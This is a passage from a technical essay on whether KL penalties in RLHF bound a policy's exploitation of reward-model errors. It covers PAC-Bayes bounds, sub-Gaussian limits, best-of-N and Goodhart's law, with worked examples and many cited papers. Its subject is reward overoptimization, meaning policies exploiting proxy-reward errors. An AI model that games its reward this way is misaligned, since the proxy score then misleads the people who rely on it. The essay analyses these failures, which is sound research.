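Under the same substitution, the true reward is minus the true loss, and the proxy error is the generalization error, L(h) − L̂(h). Catoni's bound therefore limits the average proxy error under a posterior in terms of the posterior's KL from the prior, even when the learner picks the posterior to maximize the proxy. This proves the budget reading for errors that come from a finite sample. One might hope that a KL penalty in RLHF does the same for a reward model's errors.

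Besides the KL, the Donsker-Varadhan limit on a policy's mean proxy error contains the term log E_π0[exp(λe)], which depends on the unknown true reward. PAC-Bayes has the same term, with the prior in place of the reference, but random sampling keeps it below λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ) with high probability, whatever the true losses are. A reward model's errors come from what it learned and failed to learn, and drawing more responses does not average them out. Unless we know something else about those errors, the term could be any size.

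### How tight the bounds are for large networks

For years these bounds were vacuous for neural networks, meaning that they exceeded the largest possible loss. Alquier works through the example of a small image classifier with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. A uniform prior over all the weight settings gives a KL of about 693,000 nats and an allowance of about 5.9. Alquier prints 13.58, but either figure makes the bound vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

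In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used a posterior that spreads probability over weights near those of the trained network. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, the posterior can be wide, which lowers the KL. Alquier reports that they bounded the error at 16–22%, when the actual error was about 3%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later used part of the data to build the prior and reached a bound of 2.8%, with an error of about 2%.

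In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) are skeptical of results that depend on priors learned from part of the data. They find that the bounds are usually close to what one would get by training on that part and using the rest as an ordinary test set. The posterior often barely differs from the prior, so nearly all the learning happens before the bound applies.

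They also prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how sample losses are distributed under the prior. A tight bound requires a prior that puts a reasonable share of its probability on good predictors. One of their cases has 500 data points and two predictors, one always right and the other wrong half the time. A uniform prior has an average sample loss of 0.25, yet Catoni's bound for the Gibbs posterior is 0.062. A prior that puts all its probability on a single predictor with a loss of 0.1 gives a looser bound of 0.155, even though its average loss is lower.

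Bounds are also improving without this use of data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) finds that classical bounds based on a network's weights exceed 100% error for networks with about 100,000 parameters or more. Its method defines the distributions over data instead of weights, and bounds the error of deep image classifiers on MNIST at 8.8–9.4%. This is about ten times their test error of 0.8–1.0%.

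For language models, the most successful approach is compression. The prior gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2^−b, where b is the number of bits needed to write it down, so a single hypothesis contributes about 0.69 nats per bit to the KL term. If the hypothesis is a change to an existing model, only the bits describing the change count, and the base model's billions of weights add nothing, provided they do not depend on the sample.

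In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this to models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. They adapt existing judges with up to 8 billion parameters to new data. The usual method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights, but even these take from 0.8 million to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, the largest dataset, which has 300,567 examples. At 0.8 million bits, the square-root formula gives an allowance of about 0.96. Lamb and colleagues found LoRA's bounds vacuous in every case.

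Their most compact method can describe a change to an 8-billion-parameter judge in 80 bits. Marking where the code ends brings this to about 63 nats, which gives an allowance of roughly 0.01 on BeaverTails. The best bounds on that dataset were between 0.169 and 0.226, so they consisted mostly of the judges' error on the sample. Using such a short description raises test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with LoRA. With only 792 examples, the size of their smallest dataset, the allowance for 80 bits is still about 0.21.

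Reinforcement learning now has similar guarantees. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where a program checks the answers, then trained a second copy of the base model to imitate it using a very compact change. Across four domains, the change took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to encode. In mathematics it took 7,726 bits, about 5,400 nats, and with 456,285 problems the main part of the allowance is about 0.08. The guaranteed accuracy across the four domains was 6–11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's. They trained the first model without a KL penalty, which the bound permits because it does not depend on how the learner finds a hypothesis.

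These guarantees apply to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes this point about earlier results for language models, noting that a bound for a version of LLaMA 2 with its weights rounded to 2 bits may not hold for the original.

### What even a tight bound leaves out

A PAC-Bayes bound compares an average over a sample with the expectation of the same quantity, so if the loss measures the wrong thing, both numbers do too. Suppose the people labeling answers mark every long answer as good. A judge that learns this habit could have a sample loss of 0.05 and a guaranteed true loss below 0.08, but both figures would measure only its agreement with those labels. Likewise, the programming results of Zhu and colleagues measure how often code passes the tests that come with each task, so incorrect code that passes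 inadequate tests counts as correct in both the sample and the guarantee.

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) divide the gap between a policy's measured and true performance into a sampling error, an error from the reward model, and an error from clipping the KL estimate. Testing on more prompts and sampling more responses reduces only the sampling error. The error from the reward model depends on how accurate the model is on its training distribution and how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution.

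The source of the examples also has to stay the same. The guarantees of Lamb and colleagues require the same model to write the responses in use as in the sample, with the same system prompt, sampling method and mix of prompts. Training a policy to get high scores from the judge changes that model, so a bound computed before training would not cover the judge's errors on the trained policy's responses.

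## Is the KL in a PAC-Bayes bound the same as the KL in language model training?

The two divergences use the same formula but compare different distributions. A PAC-Bayes bound compares distributions over hypotheses, such as the possible weights of a network, while the penalty in RLHF compares distributions over responses. In general, neither determines the other. Only the PAC-Bayes bound divides its KL by a sample size.

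| | KL(Q‖P) in a PAC-Bayes bound | KL(π‖π0) in language model training |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions over | Hypotheses, often network weights | Responses to a prompt |
| Measured from | A prior fixed before the sample | The reference policy |
| What is random | The sample of n examples | The response that the policy gives |
| Role of sample size | n divides the KL | Nothing divides the KL |
| What the bound controls | The gap between sample loss and true loss | The mean of a chosen function, such as the proxy error, given how that function behaves under π0 |

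PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning also belong in the left-hand column. In Milani Fard and colleagues' car experiment, the hypotheses were predictions of future reward, so the KL did not measure changes in how the car drove. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses a KL over the policy's parameters, with a prior that can come from earlier tasks.

A network's weights can change without changing its responses, as when its hidden units are reordered. Suppose the prior and posterior are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every weight, one centered on the original weights and the other on the reordered ones. If the centers are a distance of 1 apart, KL(Q‖P) is 1/(2·0.01²), or 5,000 nats, even though the policies at the two centers are identical.

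Drawing weights from Q and then a response from the resulting network defines a single policy, π_Q, and the prior P defines π_P in the same way. Discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so KL(π_Q‖π_P) is at most KL(Q‖P) for every prompt. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, use this correspondence between distributions and policies to improve systems such as recommenders from records of their past choices. They prove that any policy is a mixture of deterministic rules, and they choose a prior whose mixture is the old system. With such a prior, a small KL over rules guarantees a small policy KL. A small policy KL does not guarantee a small KL(Q‖P), as the reordered network shows, so the policy KL from a training run cannot replace KL(Q‖P) in a bound.

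### Both divergences in one theorem

Both divergences appear in the analysis of RLHF by Tang and colleagues, so it would be easy to make that substitution there. They test a policy on n prompts and draw m responses to each. The measured objective is the average learned reward minus β times an estimate of the policy KL. The target is the same objective with the true reward and the exact KL. Training code often clips each log ratio, ℓ = log(π/π0), to [−τ, τ] so that a few extreme values don't dominate the estimate, and the analysis includes this step.

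For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q over the policy's parameters, the gap between the measured and target objectives is at most the sum of the three errors described earlier:

sampling error = (1 + 2βτ)·(1 + 1/√m)·√( (KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ)) / (2n) )

reward error = E_Q[C]·√MSE

clipping error = β·E[ |ℓ − clip(ℓ)| ]

MSE is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution its training data came from, and C measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution.

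KL(Q‖P) appears only in the sampling error. Suppose developers save 20 checkpoints during training, then use the test prompts to pick the best. With a uniform prior over the checkpoints, KL(Q‖P) is log 20, or 3.0 nats. For n = 10,000, m = 4, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.06. This bound is the same whether the checkpoints are 20 nats or 200 nats from the reference policy.

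The policy KL cancels out of the reward error because the objectives with the learned and true rewards both subtract the same β·KL(π‖π0). Their difference is the mean proxy error, E_π[e]. Tang and colleagues bound this by C times the reward model's root-mean-square error, where C = √(1 + χ²) and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that gives much more weight than KL to large increases in probability. C is 1 for a policy that matches the reward model's training distribution and 10 for a policy that always gives a response with a 1% probability there. In the second case, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives a bound of 1, the full range of the reward.

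If someone puts a policy KL of 20 nats into the sampling formula instead of 3.0, the result is about 0.11. The formula bounds only the error due to chance in drawing the test sample, so 0.11 is not a limit on the harm from 20 nats of optimization, though it could be mistaken for one.

The policy KL affects the clipping error. If the average log ratio is 20 and the code clips at τ = 10, the error is at least 0.05·10 = 0.5. Raising τ reduces this error but increases the sampling error. Tang and colleagues find that the fraction of log ratios clipped at the best threshold shrinks as the test grows, and is about 4.4% for one fixed policy in this example. They also find that when every response costs the same, the bound favors sampling one response per prompt for as many prompts as possible.

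*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes a linear reward and includes the exact policy KL in the objective. This KL is part of the quantity to be estimated, whereas the KL in a PAC-Bayes bound measures the complexity of the hypothesis.

### When the responses are the hypotheses

The two divergences coincide if the hypotheses are the responses themselves. For a single prompt, let the true reward r(y), between 0 and 1, be the average score that a large population of judges would give response y. Draw n judges independently from this population, each able to score any response, and let r̂(y) be their average score for y.

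Each judge now serves as an example. The loss of a response on a judge is one minus the judge's score, so the sample loss is 1 − r̂(y) and the true loss is 1 − r(y). The prior P is π0 and the posterior Q is π, so KL(Q‖P) is KL(π‖π0).

The PAC-Bayes proof carries over. For any response fixed in advance, the n scores are independent and have mean r(y), so Maurer's bound applies. The reference policy doesn't depend on which judges were drawn, so the averages over judges and responses can change places. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

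E_π[r̂] − E_π[r] ≤ √( (KL(π‖π0) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The left-hand side is the mean proxy error. The bound covers policies trained to maximize r̂, so in this setting a KL budget caps how far optimization can exploit the proxy. For δ = 0.05 and 100 judges, the cap is 0.28 with a budget of 10 nats and 0.73 with 100 nats. With 10,000 judges and 10 nats, it is 0.03.

Optimization can produce errors close to these caps. Suppose the reference gives 22,026 responses with equal probability, all with a true reward of 0.5, and each judge scores each response 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. With 100 judges, the highest-scoring response will typically have an average score of about 0.70. A policy that always gives that response has a KL of log 22,026, or 10 nats, and a proxy error of about 0.20, compared with a cap of 0.28.

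RLHF averages the KL over many prompts, and the argument extends to that case. For 1,000 prompts with n independent judges each, let a hypothesis be a list of 1,000 responses, one per prompt. The KL for the list is the sum of the KLs for the prompts, and the number of evaluations is 1,000n. The two factors of 1,000 cancel. For a budget K on the mean KL, fixed in advance, Catoni's version of the bound gives

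mean proxy error ≤ √( (K + log(1/δ)/1000) / (2n) ),

which is 0.22 for K = 10 and n = 100. Adding prompts hardly helps, because each new prompt gives the policy another set of lucky scores to find. What matters is the number of judges per prompt. In the theorem of Tang and colleagues, by contrast, n counts prompts, and a larger n does reduce the contribution of KL(Q‖P).

### Texts that data can score

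Image classification with CLIP is a real task with this structure. CLIP matches images to text, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) treated the descriptions as hypotheses and used a language model as the prior. Labeled images take the place of judges, since each one can be used to score any set of descriptions. For one chosen set, the KL is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the language model.

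One of their search methods built descriptions one token at a time, choosing each token to maximize accuracy plus β times the token's log-probability. This is a greedy version of the KL-penalized objective, restricted to policies that always give the same output. On the ImageNet photo dataset, they guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 percentage points of the test error. The best earlier guarantee they list with a prior that did not depend on the data was 93%.

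The KL depends heavily on the choice of prior. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token of a description would add 10.8 nats to the KL under a uniform prior. An ordinary phrase adds much less if the prior is a language model.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applied the idea to prompts that ask a language model to detect hate speech, using at most 160 labeled comments per prompt. An automated search for accuracy alone found a long prompt with a KL of 83 nats. Its error was 8.7% on the sample but 14.1% on new comments. A search that minimized the PAC-Bayes bound instead found "Is this hate speech?", which had a KL of 17 nats and an error of 13.1% on the sample and 11.2% on new comments. The bound for the short prompt was loose, guaranteeing an error of at most 46.8% with 90% confidence, and the results come from a single small dataset. But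 they fit the pattern the theory predicts, since the prompt with the larger KL owed more of its accuracy on the sample to luck.

Programs can work the same way, with tests as the judges. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives a bound for any program f that passes all N tests, when the tests are independent draws from the inputs the program will face:

error rate ≤ ( log(1/π0(f)) + log(1/δ) ) / N.

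Here log(1/π0(f)) is the KL from π0 of a policy that always writes f. If this KL is 50 nats and f passes all 1,000 tests, its error rate is at most 5.3%, at 95% confidence. The bound has no square root because f passed every test. It requires correct tests drawn at random, but a typical programming task comes with a few hand-picked ones.

### Why a learned reward model breaks the argument

A reward model is a single fixed function, so using it to score a response 10,000 times gives the same score every time, and n is still 1.

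Using many judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. If we divide the rewards in the earlier three-response example by 3, so that they lie between 0 and 1, the odd string C has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A policy that always gives C has a KL of 4.6 nats. If 10,000 judges all overrate C in this way, the formula caps the error at 0.025, but the actual error is 1.

The theorem is still correct. It guarantees that r̂ is close to the average score of the population the judges were drawn from, but that population also overrates C. This violates the assumption that each response's error averages to zero over the draw of judges, which the proof requires to keep log E_π0[exp(λe)] small.

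Developers sometimes average an ensemble of reward models, but averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. Models trained on the same comparisons aren't independent draws. If the people who made those comparisons all prefer long answers, every model will learn that preference.

The derivation also assumes that every judge can score every response, but human feedback usually covers only the responses people were shown. Sakhi and colleagues face a similar limitation, because the old recommender's records contain outcomes only for the items it recommended. They correct for this by dividing each recorded outcome by the probability that the old recommender would choose that item. They replace any probability below a floor τ with τ, because small probabilities make the estimate unstable.

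The correction makes the bound much looser. One example has 10,000 records, a KL of 10 nats, losses between −1 and 0, a probability floor of 0.1 and an estimated loss of −0.5. The basic bound that Sakhi and colleagues start from then gives an allowance of 0.63, compared with 0.03 when every evaluation can score every option. They consider that bound far from optimal and derive tighter ones. But a long response from a language model may have a probability below one in a billion, so a floor of 0.1 would remove nearly all of the correction, and a floor low enough to keep it would make the bound useless. Learning from comparisons of language model responses therefore requires some assumption about how scores for one response carry over to others.

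### An intermediate case: learning from N comparisons

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) make such an assumption in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* and obtain a bound that contains both a policy KL and a sample size. The data are N pairwise comparisons of responses. The learner considers a class of reward functions with values from 0 to R and assumes that the true reward is one of them.

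Their algorithm is pessimistic. For each candidate policy, it looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low score relative to a baseline policy. It then picks the policy that does best under these pessimistic reward functions, after subtracting a KL penalty with β = 1/√N. A policy that relies on responses the data barely cover will do badly, because some plausible reward function gives those responses low scores.

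Let π be any policy we would like to match, and π̂ the policy that the algorithm returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in mean true reward is at most

E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ( A·(C_π² + 1) + KL(π‖π0) ) / √N.

The coefficient A depends on R, δ and the size of the class of reward functions. The coverage coefficient C_π is large when reward functions that agree on the data can score π differently.

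The KL in this bound is between the comparison policy π and the reference policy π0, and does not involve the trained policy π̂. It appears because the objective penalizes π by β·KL(π‖π0), which equals KL(π‖π0)/√N when β = 1/√N. If π is 10 nats from π0 and N = 10,000, the term adds 0.1 to the bound. The term measures how much the penalty may keep the learner from a good policy far from π0, not how far the learner can exploit errors in the reward.

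Coverage protects against exploitation here, and it usually dominates the bound. If R = 1, C_π = 1 and the logarithm of the class size divided by δ is 100, the coverage term with 10,000 comparisons is about 1.7, which is more than the full range of the reward. Coverage can also be far worse than one would expect from the KL. If the comparison policy always gives a response that has probability 1% under the reference policy, the KL is only 4.6 nats, but C_π can be about 7 when the comparisons and the baseline both come from the reference policy. Because the bound squares C_π, the coverage term would be about 25 times as large as with C_π = 1.

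More data is useful because of the assumption about the true reward. If every reward function in the class overrates the odd string C, no number of comparisons will correct the mistake, and the theorem doesn't apply.

For practical use, Liu and colleagues convert their algorithm into DPO plus a term that rewards imitating a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data. This gives a theoretical reason for the remedy that Lambert describes. Suppose the only data point is a comparison in which response a beats response b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once b has zero probability, even if half of the probability has gone to a bad response that nobody compared. The added term moves all of the probability to a. In their experiments with two series of chat models, the combination did better than DPO alone.

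The conversion requires a condition similar to convexity on the class of reward functions. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that large language models don't satisfy the convexity conditions behind such guarantees, and prove that without convexity the combined objective can fail to match policies that the data cover well. They also show that a KL penalty alone is too weak to prevent over-optimization. They propose changing one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, with a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

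Huang and colleagues also explain why over-optimization differs from ordinary overfitting. A learner with partial data has to predict what would happen if it gave responses that nobody has evaluated. New comparisons from the old policy may never include those responses, while feedback on the current policy's own responses does. In their view, better algorithms can avoid much of the damage even with a fixed dataset, because existing methods don't make full use of their data.

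Two later analyses measure success differently from Liu and colleagues, who count only the true reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) scores a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses the KL in the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π), and proves that the data needed to come within ε of the best penalized objective grow in proportion to 1/ε. In the bound of Liu and colleagues, the data needed grow as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many. The faster rate still requires data that cover the comparison policy. It also applies only to the penalized objective, and the policy that maximizes that objective may have a lower true reward than one farther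 from the reference.

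## How much proxy error can a policy exploit within a given KL?

A learned reward model's errors don't average out, so any limit on exploiting them requires an assumption about how often the reference policy's responses have large errors. The usual assumption is that extreme errors are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The mean proxy error can then rise by at most a constant times the square root of the KL.

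### The square-root bound

Let μ be the mean proxy error under the reference policy. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every λ,

E_π0[exp(λ(e − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Now put λ(e − μ) into the Donsker-Varadhan inequality and divide by λ. For every positive λ and every policy with a KL of at most K,

E_π[e] − μ ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

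The first term shrinks as λ grows and the second one increases. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where the two are equal, and this gives

E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ σ√(2K).

With σ = 1, the mean error can rise by at most 2 at K = 2 and by at most 4 at K = 8. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same derivation for rewards. Unlike Catoni's bound, this bound involves no random sample, so λ can depend on K and the bound has no failure probability.

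Bounded errors are always sub-Gaussian. If they span a range M, the scale is at most M/2 and the bound becomes M√(K/2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives this form for a KL averaged over prompts. In the three-response example, the range is 3 and the KL at β = 1 is 0.30 nats, so the bound on the rise is 1.16, compared with an actual rise of 0.33.

Part of that slack comes from using M/2 as σ. For an error that equals 3 in 1% of responses and 0 otherwise, the smallest valid σ is 0.98, which lowers the allowance to 0.76. This σ is still more than three times the error's standard deviation of 0.30, because a rare large error adds little to the variance but a lot to the average of exp(λe), which the bound depends on.

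Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic, because most reward models produce their score with a final linear layer that has no upper limit. Some scores may also have heavier tails than a Gaussian. An error is sub-gamma, with scale σ and a second parameter c, if

log E_π0[exp(λ(e − μ))] ≤ λ²σ² / (2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c.

To get the corresponding bound, write u = λ/(1 − cλ), so that 1/λ = 1/u + c. The quantity to minimize becomes K/u + uσ²/2 + cK. The first two terms are the same as before, with u in place of λ, so

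E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ σ√(2K) + cK.

With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the bound allows the mean error to rise by 3 at K = 2 and by 8 at K = 8. Beyond 8 nats, the linear term exceeds the square-root term. Exponentially distributed errors with a mean of 1 are sub-gamma with σ = c = 1, so the bound allows a rise of 12 at 8 nats, while the largest rise any policy can achieve is about 10.4. If the tails are heavier than exponential, the average of exp(λe) is infinite for every positive λ, and this method gives no limit.

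### Policies that reach the bound

Improving the constant in σ√(2K) requires knowing more about the error, because a Gaussian error attains the bound. If the error e is Gaussian under the reference, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then reweighting the reference by exp(λe) shifts the mean to λσ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL between the two Gaussians is λ²σ²/2. Setting this equal to K gives λσ = √(2K), so the mean error is exactly σ√(2K).

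Training would produce this policy if every response had the same true reward, since the proxy would then rank responses by error alone. The three-response example also comes close to the bound. At β = 0.25, where the policy gives the overrated string 99% of the time, the KL is 4.5 nats and the mean error has risen by 2.94, which matches the bound with σ = 0.98 to two decimal places.

Other policies with the same KL may exploit much less proxy error, or none. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs whose true rewards are all 0, but the proxy wrongly scores the second one 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL of 0.28 nats and lowers the mean error from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 instead gives a KL of only 0.013 nats but raises the mean error to 0.40. That is a rise of 0.067, and the bound allows 0.082. *Scaling Laws for Reward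 Model Overoptimization* (2022) similarly notes that small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL, and that other changes increase KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward.

### A ceiling on reward

The derivation works for any function of the response, including the proxy reward. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with scale s under the reference, no policy within the budget can raise its mean by more than s√(2K). Mroueh emphasizes that a better training algorithm cannot exceed this bound, and offers it as an explanation for why the proxy reward grew roughly as √KL in experiments. A later version of the paper, Mroueh and Nitsure (2025), keeps the square-root bound and its condition on the tails.

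The ceiling also connects the penalty weight β to the budget K when rewards have no upper limit. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses it to cap the KL-penalized objective. No policy can beat the reference on that objective by more than s²/(2β), the largest value of s√(2K) − βK. A policy that does at least as well as the reference on it must have βK ≤ s√(2K), so its KL is at most 2s²/β². With s = 1 and β = 0.5, its KL is at most 8 nats. If the proxy reward is Gaussian with the same s and β, the exact optimum has a KL of 2 nats.

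### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is a way to optimize a proxy without any training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends it for studying over-optimization because it is easy to analyze, and treats its KL from the reference as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. That KL satisfies

KL ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

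The proof replaces responses by their ranks. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward, so that a single draw from the reference has a uniformly distributed rank. The highest of N independent ranks is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). The KL of this density from the uniform one is

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N.

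Turning ranks back into responses cannot increase the KL, by the data-processing inequality. Mroueh's version uses exponential random variables instead of uniform ranks, and allows for responses that share a score.

Many papers had used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound and can be far too high. If a model has two equally likely answers, a policy that always gives the better one has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the model. Best-of-N can never exceed that, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The formula's error is small when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is often true of long responses but usually not of one-word answers. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, for instance, the error is at most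 0.002 nats at N = 1,000.

Together, the formula and the square-root ceiling give an upper bound on the gain from best-of-N. If the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the actual gain is the expected maximum of N draws.

| N | KL (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
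| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 3.85 |

At N = 1,000, best-of-N achieves 94% of the largest score gain possible for any policy with the same KL. If all the variation in scores is error, the proxy overrates the returned response by 3.24 standard deviations on average.

In the three-response example, best-of-N exploits the proxy much less than the tilted policy does. Best-of-4 has an actual KL of 0.45 nats, a mean error of 0.12 and a mean true reward of 0.72. The tilted policy with the same KL has a mean error of 0.49 and a mean true reward of 0.47. Best-of-4 can multiply the probability of the odd string C by at most four, whereas tilting multiplies it by about 16.

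### From proxy reward to true reward

Developers can measure the proxy reward, but a safety argument is about the true one. Mroueh relates the two by comparing the trained policy π̂, which is the reference tilted by exp(r̂/β), with an ideal policy π_r, tilted by exp(r/β). On the KL-penalized objective with the true reward, π̂ can score no higher than π_r. On the objective with the proxy reward, π̂ has the best possible score. Subtracting one objective from the other cancels the KL and leaves

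E_π̂[e] ≥ β·log E_π_r[exp(e/β)].

The right-hand side is at least the mean error of the ideal policy, so training on the proxy produces, on average, at least as much overestimation as the ideal policy would have.

The gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in error. Mroueh assumes that the overestimation, measured relative to the reference's mean error, is at least δ times the KL of the ideal policy. The gain in true reward is then at most

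s√(2·KL(π̂‖π0)) − δ·KL(π_r‖π0).

Suppose both policies have a KL of K, with s = 1 and δ = 0.5. This ceiling rises to 1 at K = 2 and falls back to 0 at K = 8. Mroueh uses this result to explain why the true reward declines as optimization continues. But the ceiling falls because the result assumes that overestimation grows in proportion to KL. If the error is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, its mean cannot rise by more than √(2K), so growth at a rate of 0.5 per nat has to stop by 8 nats, where the ceiling reaches zero.

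This result also limits how much good the training can do, when a safety argument needs a limit on the harm. Rearranging the bound on error supplies one:

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − σ√(2K).

With σ = 1 and K = 2, a proxy gain of 3 guarantees a true gain of at least 1, but if the proxy gain is only 1.5, the bound allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.5.

For best-of-N, Mroueh instead assumes that the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response. Changing the policy can then raise the mean error by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, and that distance is about 0.99 at N = 1,000. If the proxy rewards are Gaussian with s = 1, the mean proxy reward rises by 3.24, so with ε = 0.1 the mean true reward must rise by at least 3.24 − 0.20 = 3.04. This is a strong guarantee, but the assumption rules out even one badly overrated response. If the proxy has an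 error of 3 on a single odd string, ε is at least 3 and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer method that picks among the N responses at random, with weights proportional to exp(r̂/β). For rewards between 0 and R, its KL is at most

log( N / (1 + (N−1)·exp(−R/β)) ).

At R = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000, this is 1.99 nats, and it never exceeds R/β = 2 for any N. Aminian and colleagues also bound the gain in true reward by a square-root term plus a term that grows with the proxy's error. This upper bound loosens as the proxy gets worse, so it cannot show that a worse proxy produces a smaller gain.

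Their bound on the shortfall from the best possible policy is more relevant to safety, but it is hard to make small. For best-of-N, the bound includes a term equal to the largest error times (1/√p + 1/√p̂), where p and p̂ are the reference probabilities of the responses with the highest true and proxy rewards. If both probabilities are 1% and the largest error is 0.1, this term is 2, which is twice the full range of a reward between 0 and 1.

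One experiment used responses from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with a language model judge in place of the true reward. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large N, but softening the choice made the drop smaller. The formula for best-of-N's KL depends only on N, so it gives the same limit for a weak reward model as for a strong one.

### Why the bound picks out no best K

One might hope to find a safe amount of optimization by comparing the expected gain with the allowance for error. Suppose the true reward and the error are jointly Gaussian under the reference, with variances v and w and covariance q. Tilting by the proxy reward until the KL is K changes their means by

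true reward: √(2K)·(v + q)/√(v + w + 2q)

error: √(2K)·(w + q)/√(v + w + 2q).

The changes in true reward and error both grow as √K, and so does the allowance, which is √w·√(2K). If v = w = 1 and the two are independent, the true reward and the error each rise by 1.41 at 2 nats and by 2.83 at 8 nats. The guaranteed gain in true reward, which is the proxy gain minus the allowance, is 0.83 at 2 nats and 1.66 at 8. This guaranteed gain keeps growing with K, so the bound never gives a reason to stop optimizing.

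With other values, such as v = 1, w = 4 and q = −1.5, the true reward falls from the start because the proxy tends to overrate worse responses. At 8 nats, the proxy reward has risen by 5.66 and the error by 7.07, while the true reward has fallen by 1.41. The bound allows the error to rise by 8 at this KL, so it holds throughout even though each additional nat lowers the true reward. A smaller K would only reduce the loss.

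The share of the proxy gain that reaches the true reward is (v + q)/(v + w + 2q) for every K. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) obtain the same share when optimization instead keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold. They assume that the true reward varies more than the error (v > w), which guarantees a positive share because the covariance q then satisfies |q| ≤ √(vw) < v.

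They also prove that, among responses above the threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward falls to zero as the threshold rises. But the mean true reward keeps increasing. A developer who saw no correlation among the highest-scoring responses could therefore be wrong to conclude that optimization had stopped helping.

More generally, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the errors are independent and light-tailed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty improves the true reward, and that a weak enough penalty makes the improvement arbitrarily large. The result fails for heavy tails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the Gaussian model with independent noise to interpret its experiments. In that model the true reward must keep rising with the proxy reward, but in the experiments it rose and then fell, so the model can't account for all of the errors.

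If the proxy error is sub-gamma, the bound does give a reason to stop increasing the KL. For example, if the proxy gain at a KL of K nats is 2√(2K) and the error has σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the guaranteed gain is √(2K) − K/2, which is largest at K = 2. The best K depends heavily on c, and halving c to 0.25 moves it to 8.

### The unknown scale

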